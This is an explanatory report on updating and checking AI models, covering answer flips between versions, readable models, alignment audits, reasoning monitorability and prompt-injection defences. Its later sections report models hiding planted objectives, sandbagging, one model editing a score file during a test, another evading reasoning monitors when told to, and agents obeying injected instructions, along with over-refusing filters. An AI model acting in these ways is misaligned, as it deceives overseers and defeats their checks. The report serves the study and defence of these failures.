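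The changes also differed by subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, so an update that raised the average score could still be worse for a physics teacher. Cacioli found a similar loss in law when Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, but the total number of questions on which Qwen got worse was no higher than shuffling the version labels could produce.

Repeated sampling takes more computing, but not necessarily ten times as much. Cacioli estimated that three runs per question would be reliable enough for many comparisons. A maintenance team could also compare repeated runs of the old version and use the resulting flip rate as a baseline for judging the new one.

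### Whether simpler models flip less

Retraining a model breaks some of its correct answers even when the training data and design stay the same. Xie and colleagues retrained BERT, an early language model with 110 million weights, and changed only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. Accuracy changed by less than one point on each of four tasks, but the new copy broke between 2.6% and 4.8% of the old copy's correct answers. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports the same effect on tasks where a model outputs a structure, and a larger effect when the new model had a different kind of design.

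Larger networks did not flip more correct answers to wrong ones in Yan and colleagues' experiments. When they trained the image classifier ResNet-18 twice, the second copy misclassified 9.2% of the images the first had classified correctly. This flip rate was about 6.6% for the much larger ResNet-152, mostly because it was more accurate. If a new model's mistakes fell at random, its flip rate would equal its error rate, which was 30.3% for ResNet-18 and 21.7% for ResNet-152. Both models' flip rates were about three-tenths of their error rates, so size made little difference after accounting for accuracy.

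Changing a language model's design seemed to break more answers than changing its size. Xie and colleagues found that replacing BERT with a larger BERT broke only slightly more answers on average than retraining the original. Replacing it with ALBERT, a smaller model with a different design, broke more on all four tasks they compared.

None of these experiments included a model that people can read, so they do not directly test the case for simplicity. A scorecard has the clear advantage that if the bank recalculates its points from the same data, using a method with a single best solution, it gets the same points and no decisions flip. New data can still change all the points.

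### Training a new model to keep old answers

In distillation, a new model learns to imitate another model's outputs as well as to give correct answers. Yan and colleagues adapted it so that the new model copies the old one mainly where the old one was right. For each training image, they minimised

error on the correct label + w × difference from the old model's output,

with w = 6 if the old model had classified the image correctly and w = 1 otherwise. This cut ResNet-18's flip rate from 9.2% to 3.4% and raised its error rate by only 0.2 points. Choosing the weight takes care. With w = 21 instead of 6 for correctly classified images, the flip rate was about 10%, slightly worse than with no treatment.

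Imitating an old model can also make a better new model less accurate. When the new model had both a larger network and more training data, imitation reduced the flip rate from 5.5% to 3.8% but raised the new model's error rate from 23.8% to 27.9%.

Averaging the outputs of many networks reduces flips without imitation, because the networks' individual differences partly cancel out. With 16 copies of ResNet-18 in both the old and the new system, Yan and colleagues got a flip rate of 2.3% and better accuracy, but each answer took about 16 times as much computing. On language tasks, Xie and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models reduced flips by 56% when the old and new models had the same design, but by only 21% when the new one was larger. Distillation reduced flips by 31% and 36% in those two cases.

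*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for businesses that adapt a general model to a particular task. These businesses often leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. After an update, MUSCLE trains a "compatibility adapter" word by word, pulling it towards the new model's output when the adapter predicts the correct next word and towards the old model's output when it doesn't. This reduced negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The business has to train a separate adapter for each task, which requires training examples and the weights of both versions. It can discard the old model afterwards.

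Echterhoff and colleagues argue that even replacing one wrong answer with another can matter, since users may have learned to work around the old mistake. The negative flip rate ignores such changes, so it can understate how much an update disrupts users.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy for a narrower kind of update, in which an image classifier gains new categories. A classifier gives every category a score and picks the highest. Its margin is the gap between the correct category's score and the best of the others, and adding categories tends to shrink it. Ricci and colleagues add a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores during training, so the model has to learn larger margins for the old categories, and remove the bonus afterwards. Because this makes the model worse at recognising the new categories,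 they also train a separate new model without the bonus and have the final model learn from both it and the old one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the flip rate for old categories fell from 12.3% to 8.2% with no loss of overall accuracy. The drawback is having to train the extra model.

A team can also decide, before making a change, how many correct answers it is willing to lose. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, did this for a model that answers questions about images and needed to learn when to decline. One existing method lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 points, but that was the net result of 62 broken answers and 41 repairs. Zhang instead added a separate check that could replace an answer with "none of the above", without changing the model's weights. The check's threshold was set to break at most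 0.5% of answers in a calibration set. On 5,626 new answerable questions it broke eight, and the share of unanswerable questions that the system correctly declined rose from 55% to 74%. With its usual threshold, the same check raised that share to 92% but broke 298 answers. Since the check can only veto answers, the only error it can introduce is rejecting a correct one, but it also can't correct a wrong answer to an answerable question.

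### Sending some requests back to the old model

A team that keeps both versions running could use selective fallback, which means sending risky requests to the old version. This recovers some broken answers but gives up some repaired ones. If the shop sent a random 10% of its 1,000 questions to the old version, it would recover about five of the 48 broken answers and lose about 11 of the 108 repairs. It would gain overall only if its selection rule were more than 2.25 times as likely to pick a broken answer as a repaired one.

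Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that could guide the selection. On MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence ranked a broken answer as riskier than a preserved one 82–85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In real use nobody knows which old answers were right, and on the full set of questions the figure fell to 59–63%. Comparing the probabilities the two models assigned to the same answer helped more often in programming and harder mathematics. But disagreement between the models can indicate that the update fixed an answer as easily as that it broke one. No sign worked best for every task or update, and combining several rarely helped.

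They then sent 10% of requests back to the old model in three cases:

| Update and task | Broken answers recovered by comparing the models | Change in accuracy (points) | Broken answers recovered using the new model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 → 2.5, school mathematics | 26.7% | −0.3 | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1, programming (MBPP) | 30.8% | 0.0 | 15.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2, programming (HumanEval) | 29.4% | +1.8 | 0.0% |

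Only the Gemma case showed a clear gain, and 1.8 points on a benchmark of 164 tasks is about three answers. The researchers also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a team that had to choose in advance would probably do worse. Comparing the models this way requires running both on every request and seeing their internal probabilities, which commercial suppliers often don't provide.

### Keeping an old version until its retirement

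The simplest way to avoid flips is to keep using the old version. A business "pins" a version by naming that exact release in its code, so that the supplier's newer releases don't replace it automatically. The business may still change its prompts and policy pages, but its existing test results remain useful because the weights are the same.

Pinning can let a business skip a bad release. On one of Yu and colleagues' datasets, EXAM's share of exact matches fell from 47.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 15.2% with Qwen 3, then rose to 56.4% with Qwen 3.5. A team using EXAM would have avoided the drop by moving straight from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.5. A team using UMBRELA would have done better to stay with Qwen 2.5, which scored 58.1% compared with 36.1% for Qwen 3.5. Each team would have needed to test every release with its own prompt to find this out.

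A business that pins an old version misses the repairs in the new one. For as long as the shop keeps its old assistant, it gets 60 more wrong answers per 1,000 than it would from the new one. An old version may be cheaper to run, since suppliers sometimes cut its price. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3.5 Turbo three times in a year.

A business that rents a model version can use it only until the supplier retires it. On that date, which the supplier chooses, the business must take on the changes from every release it skipped at once. It can prepare by running a newer version on the same conversations while the old one is still available, and adjusting its prompt before it switches. A business that runs a model from downloaded weights faces no such deadline, but has to maintain the hardware and serving software itself.

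## Experiments on finding faults in readable and unreadable models

A business that switches to a new model has to find that model's faults, preferably before customers do. If the model is readable, a person can find some of them without running tests, as the bank's clerk did when checking the new line in the scorecard. This helps only if a readable model can do the job about as well as an opaque one and the people who look at it notice its mistakes.

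### How accurate readable models are

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that, contrary to a common assumption, a readable model need not be less accurate, particularly when predicting from structured data (tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or income). She argued that on such data a neural network often has no significant advantage over a short list of rules, provided that somebody prepares the data carefully.

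One of her examples predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS chose these rules from data on Broward County, Florida, by minimising

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

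With λ = 0.01, for example, the program adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from the same county, the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs that the American justice system uses in bail and parole decisions.

The long list of inputs also makes typing errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin notes that such errors have sometimes determined bail decisions.

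COMPAS is a weak test of opaque models, though, because it is secret rather than complicated. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if the company published it. Her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team correct errors in the data and discard false assumptions about how the data arose, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. The most accurate models they found were readable and had few inputs.

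Rudin also helped build the readable credit model for FICO's data mentioned earlier. It matched the black boxes in a 2018 contest and won a prize, even though the organisers had told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. She had worked on many high-stakes problems in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had not yet come across one that needed a black box. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with structured data.

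Readable models can also take more work to build. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand, adding and removing questions and rounding the points. Newer software can solve moderately sized problems of this kind in minutes, but someone who knows the field still has to decide what the model's users would find readable.

### Many models that fit equally well

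Rudin explains the success of readable models by arguing that very different models can fit the same data about equally well. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past loans, and a model predicts 80% of them correctly. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the bank has little reason to prefer this model to one that scores 79%. Very different models may fall within that range. Rudin calls the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one the "Rashomon set", and argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model.

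The argument doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists or that anyone can find it. Some of the searches are among the hardest problems in computing. More data also lets the bank detect smaller differences in accuracy, which may leave fewer models in the set.

Replacing an opaque model with an equally accurate readable one would still cause negative flips, because the two can disagree about individual applicants.

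### Pictures and conversations

Readability is harder to define for images, because a rule about a single pixel means nothing to a person. Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. To classify a sparrow, it might match the bird's head and throat to a head and throat from those images. The network adds up the similarities to get its answer, so the comparison is part of the calculation and not an explanation produced afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from.

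These networks are only partly readable. The comparison happens in a layer at the end of an ordinary neural network, so a person can see which two heads matched but not why the earlier layers produced similar numbers for them. If the network confuses two species, its maintainers can find the misleading match quickly but may still have to retrain the network to remove it.

No known fully readable model can hold an open-ended conversation. Rudin's argument therefore supports using readable code for the shop's refund decision, but leaves open how to check the part of the assistant that reads the message.

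### Whether people notice a readable model's mistakes

A readable model could still fail to help the people who use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 3,800 people across four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that added up amounts for features such as floor area and bathrooms. Some saw the amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but the two versions' rounded predictions were almost always identical, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

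People who could see how the two-feature model worked were better at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were shown the eight-feature model as a black box. On average, everyone would have done better by copying the model.

The researchers then showed people an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. The table shows how much less people corrected this price when they could see the model's workings. The effects are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

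| Experiment | People compared | Reduction in correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices scaled down to typical American levels | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3. People estimated every price before seeing the model | 802 | About 0 |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. Warning that the apartment was unusual | 403 | About 0 |

A reduction of 0.37 means that about 64% of the people who didn't see the workings corrected the price more than the average person who did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, since a one-line warning removed the difference. Asking people for their own estimate first may also have made them look at the apartment more carefully.

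The participants were members of the public working with one simple model, so bank staff who use the same scorecard every day might do better. Being able to read the model did help the researchers, who chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see how much each bathroom added. They note that a black box would have made this kind of analysis harder. Readability therefore helped people who were looking for inputs on which the model would fail, but hindered people who were judging one case at a time and had no reason to suspect a fault.

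### Explanations and reliance

Another approach is to keep the opaque model and explain each of its answers. Rudin objects that such an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without describing how the model works. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that the score was racially biased. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern. A maintainer who relied on the approximation might look for a racial term to delete and find none.

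Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gave people an AI system's predictions, sometimes with explanations written by a language model. The explanations increased average reliance on the predictions but did not clearly improve accuracy. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. People also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive.

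A short calculation shows how more reliance on a fairly good system can fail to help. Suppose people make yes-or-no decisions with a system that is right 70% of the time. The change in their accuracy is

0.7 × (rise in reliance on correct advice) − 0.3 × (rise in reliance on wrong advice).

Suppose a model's advice is correct 70% of the time. If people follow correct advice three percentage points more often and wrong advice seven points more often, their accuracy does not change. If they follow both five points more often, their accuracy rises by two points, even though they have become no better at spotting mistakes. Higher accuracy in joint decisions is therefore not enough to show that people understand the system better.

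The same paper cites a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often give no benefit beyond that of seeing the prediction alone. Causal explanations may work better. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which they helped people recognise when an AI system was unreliable.

People may also do better with the evidence behind an answer than with an explanation of it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 online workers checked facts with an AI system. Those who said they relied on the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the underlying evidence. This is a correlation, and people who already distrusted the system may have preferred to check for themselves. For the shop, it suggests showing staff the refund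 policy the assistant retrieved, so they can compare it with the answer.

### Searching a model for a planted objective

Auditors have more time than users and are looking for faults. To measure how well they do, researchers train a model to have a fault and see whether the auditors can find it without being told what it is. The advantage of this test, called an auditing game, over auditing an ordinary model is that the researchers know what the fault is.

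Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 with a language model they had trained to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its own training and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different levels of access searched for the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. With only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Repeating the game with the same people could not improve the estimate, because they already knew the answer.

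Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, replaced the teams with AI agents that could start afresh each time. An agent with tools for chat, data analysis and reading the model's internals found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It often fixed on an early hypothesis and stopped considering others. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

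If the agents' attempts were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of four succeeded (1 − 0.87⁴). Pooling more attempts should have done better, so probably either the agents tended to miss the same faults or the system that combined their findings sometimes picked the wrong finding. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, which may have made the results better than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

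Two other agents had narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers named in advance, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person then had to read the many conversations it flagged.

### Auditing 56 models

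Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with published weights, because testing on a single planted objective cannot show whether a method of finding faults works in general. The behaviours included constant flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour, and then trained the models not to admit to it, also in two ways, which produced 56 models.

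An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and most sets added one more tool. The best three sets used a second language model to generate many varied prompts. In text completion, the tested model continued plain text instead of replying as an assistant. In user sampling, the model wrote the user's next message, and in prefilling, it had to begin its answer with words the agent chose.

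| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering internal signals to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. On models trained with documents and the weaker of the two methods for preventing admissions, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

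Tools that read a model's internals could still help with particular faults. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation when a user discussed specific laws. On one of these models, ordinary chat revealed it in only one of 16 attempts. A tool that lists recognisable concepts in the model's internal activity showed several related to regulation, and the agent then found the behaviour in eight attempts. However, it found the behaviour in 15 with two of the prompting tools.

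These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's earlier work, which found that tools for reading a model's internals and a search of the training data were key to solving the Marks game. The training method may explain part of the difference. Marks and colleagues also trained their model on documents describing its behaviour, and the models on which reading the internals helped in AuditBench were also trained this way. More recently, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, reports that activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, give auditing agents no clear gains.

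The agent often failed to make good use of helpful tools. In two-thirds of the attempts where it had a plain version of text completion, it never used the tool. It also misread good evidence. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing code that fitted only the test cases. A tool for reading the model's internals pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. More capable agents may make fewer such mistakes.

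### What a failed search is worth

These success rates can show how much an audit should reassure a supplier. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. An audit would find the fault, if it exists, with probability s, and it never confirms a fault that isn't there. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance that the model has the fault is

0.1(1 − s)/(0.1(1 − s) + 0.9).

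With s = 0.58, the rate for the best tool, the chance falls from 10% to 4.5%. With s = 0.222, the average rate for AuditBench's hardest group of models, it falls only to 8%. The supplier can't tell which figure applies because it doesn't know which group its model resembles.

The calculation also assumes that somebody can tell real faults from false alarms. In AuditBench, the agent ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. A supplier would have to check all ten without knowing whether any was correct. If it ran the agent 16 times, it would miss fewer faults but could have 160 guesses to check.

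### Planted faults and natural ones

A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity, whereas an accidental fault might be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that the results of auditing games can depend heavily on how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to natural faults. Auditors have still missed some planted faults. In a 2025 game run by Taylor and colleagues, teams that could only question the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

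Kane and Jiao (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, looked for natural faults as well as planted ones. Their method briefly trains the model on examples of a suspected behaviour while adjusting only a small number of weights. Presumably, so little training can bring out a behaviour the model already has but cannot easily teach it a new one. The method revealed hidden behaviours in models with planted faults, which had 8 to 14 billion weights, and in ordinary open models with 27 to 35 billion. One of the ordinary models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes pretended to have run code. Before the extra training, the researchers' test prompts had not triggered this behaviour, and only a large search found prompts that did.

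This method could help find faults that appear only after a particular phrase, because the auditor doesn't need to know the phrase. But the auditor needs to suspect the behaviour, supply examples of it and be able to train the model. Kane and Jiao did not compare their method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

None of these auditing experiments included a readable model with the same planted fault, so they cannot show how much longer an opaque model takes to audit. They also don't give the cost of an audit. Anthropic says that audits take a lot of researchers' time, but gives no hours or costs. AuditBench allowed the agent to write 25,000 tokens per attempt, or roughly 19,000 words. Testing one set of tools on all 56 models took 896 attempts and up to about 22 million tokens, not counting the tools' own output. These figures exclude the human time needed to build the tools, check the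 agent's guesses and repair any faults found. A supplier may have to repeat much of this work for each new version of a model.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic have since found a more direct way to read some of what happens inside a large model, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes the list of numbers from one of a model's middle layers and estimates which words those numbers make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later on.

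To build the lens, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the numbers h in layer ℓ would alter the numbers in the final layer. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a table of effects, J:

J = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in layer ℓ).

Multiplying J by the model's current numbers gives an estimate of their usual effect on the final layer. The model already has a set of weights, W, that turns the final layer into a score for every word, so the lens can reuse it:

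word scores = softmax(W × norm(Jh)),

where "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest scores form a short list that a person can read.

Experiments show that the words on this list can affect the answer. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked the company's model Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens but not in the question or the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

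Anthropic also used the lens in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that recorded the score. As it entered the false values, the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens. The lens also showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" in another model, which researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code, even when that model's output looked normal. These examples show that the lens can reveal a fault, but not how often it would miss one or raise a false alarm.

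The patterns that the lens reads cover only a few dozen concepts at a time and less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these patterns, the model lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps but could still write fluently and find facts in a passage about as well as before. The lens might therefore show nothing unusual if the shop's assistant misread the refund policy while looking up a fact. They add that the basic lens can't identify concepts that take more than one token to write, and that its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

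### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is much easier to read than internal activity, and a second model can check it automatically. Its value to an auditor depends on whether it reveals misbehaviour, a property OpenAI calls "monitorability". *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's safety report to explain the term as the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information.

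OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledged that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the safety report as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which appeared across most output lengths.

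The evidence that Astra can evade successfully comes largely from tests that instructed it to, so it does not show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra stays within security limits better than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks.

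The fall in flags is hard to interpret on its own. In a hypothetical case where a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. Other OpenAI tests point to a real improvement, but a supplier that measures misbehaviour partly by reading a model's reasoning needs to know whether that reasoning has become less informative between versions. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

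Future designs could make written reasoning even less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before writing anything. Several safety researchers told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping that reasoning monitorable.

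## Whether security fixes hold under attack

A security fault is harder to repair than an ordinary one because attackers look for ways around the repair. Programmers have dealt with this problem for decades and have completely solved it for some kinds of fault. Language models add a new difficulty because their weaknesses may not come from any faulty line of code.

### From report to repair

Suppose a visitor discovers that the search box on the shop's website can expose other customers' addresses. The repair has five steps:

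1. The visitor reports the fault. If it affects widely used software, it usually gets a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
2. A programmer finds the lines of code that cause it.
3. The programmer rewrites those lines. The new version is the patch.
4. A regression test repeats the attack to confirm that it now fails, and other tests confirm that searching still works.
5. Everyone who runs the software installs the patch.

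The cause in this case could be SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to a database. A carelessly written program inserts the visitor's search words into the text of its own command, so the database may treat part of what the visitor typed as a command.

The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap for the search words, and the database works out the command's structure before filling the gap. Nothing the visitor types can then become a command. The fix works for inputs nobody has tried, and a programmer can confirm it is in place by reading the code.

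### Why prompt injection has no equivalent fix

In prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to process. For example, an email to the shop might contain a sentence telling the assistant to approve a refund. The risk is greatest for agents, models that can act through tools such as email or payment systems.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating prompt injection as another form of SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains that a language model does not distinguish instructions from data. The model receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. The paper calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way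 they can eliminate SQL injection.

SQL has a strict grammar, so a database can tell where a command ends. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary language has no such grammar, and cites experiments in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably taught models to separate instructions from data.

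Even perfect separation of instructions from data might not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that false data, such as the wrong payment details, can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. Agents also need to follow some of the instructions they find, such as a web page's explanation of how to use a service.

The shop's engineers therefore get stuck at the second of the five steps. They can see in the log that the assistant obeyed the email, but they have no line of code to correct. They can retrain the model or add a filter, but repeating the original email then tests only one of countless possible wordings of the attack.

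### What developers say about eliminating it

Two weeks after the NCSC's warning, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A month earlier, Anthropic had written that "no browser agent is immune" and that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk.

By mid-2026 the results looked much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But by the rule of three, that result is compatible with an attack success rate of up to 2.3%, and real attackers don't choose their attempts at random. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic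 still called prompt injection "a moving target".

### Retraining against known attacks

OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. When the model found a new class of attack that worked, the company trained a new version of the agent to resist it and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. OpenAI did not publish how often these attacks succeeded before and after the change.

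Anthropic did publish some results. It keeps a library of attacks that have worked and uses them to train later models, so the library is somewhat like a set of regression tests. The table combines Anthropic's results from November 2025 with those in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from mid-2026.

| Model and test | Attacks that succeeded, model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 test | 8.0% | 1.4% |
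| Opus 4.5, stronger 2026 test | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Opus 5, stronger 2026 test | 3.8% | 0% |

The safeguards for Opus 4.5 in the 2026 test were the strongest Anthropic had in November 2025. They had seemed to stop most attacks, but made almost no difference against stronger ones. Anthropic also changed the model's settings and the grading method between the tests, so the stronger attacks may not fully explain the change in results.

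Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same test, although it is a new model and not a patched version of Opus 4.5. Its safeguards include a classifier, a model that compares each action with the user's request before the action runs. Anthropic did not say how often the classifier blocks legitimate actions.

Attacks are also more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The observed 63% suggests that some situations resist repeated attacks while others give way quickly. A supplier that quotes only the single-attempt rate understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

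Attack success rates against Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, varied widely across independent tests. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, and 9.0% of the time on its own, harder benchmark. When other researchers adapted their attacks to the defence, the rate was 96%, according to Narisetty and colleagues. The same study tested twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, and adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

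### Filters and false refusals

A filter can block only the attacks it detects, and attackers can keep changing their wording. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested each defence with attacks that adapted to it. When protecting GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, a filter called PIGuard blocked every attack in a fixed set, but adaptive attacks got past it 28.0% of the time.

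Stricter filters cause more false refusals, blocking legitimate work. Li and colleagues tested for these with 60 tasks in which the agent had to follow harmless instructions it met along the way, such as a checkout page telling it to log in. They combined these tasks with attacks to make 560 test cases. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4o.

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
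|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filters input | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters input | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Progent | Restricts which tools the agent may use | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Restricts the agent to a plan, with checked exceptions | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
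| CaMeL | Restricts the agent to a fixed plan | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PIGuard stopped nearly all the attacks but also kept the agent from doing most of its work. PromptGuard2 didn't reduce the work the agent completed when there was no attack, but when it detected one, it discarded the whole page or message, including information the agent needed. An attacker who failed to take over the agent could therefore still prevent it from finishing its task.

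GPT-4o is an old model, and Li and colleagues say their attacks are relatively weak against the newest models. But false refusals remain a problem. Ma and colleagues found that one filter cut the share of ordinary tasks a newer model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

### Designs that limit what the system may do

The NCSC recommends accepting that a model may be fooled and using ordinary code to limit the consequences. In one simple version, the model's permissions drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. For example, while the shop's assistant reads a stranger's email, it could do only what the shop would let that stranger do directly. The code that enforces this limit can be short enough to check by reading, in line with the principle of economy of mechanism.

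Another design makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to pay a particular bill, it plans to open the bill and send one payment. Text inside the bill can't add another step. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six such designs and cautions that a fixed plan does not protect against instructions in the user's own request. The shop's customers write the requests, so it would still need its separate cap on refunds.

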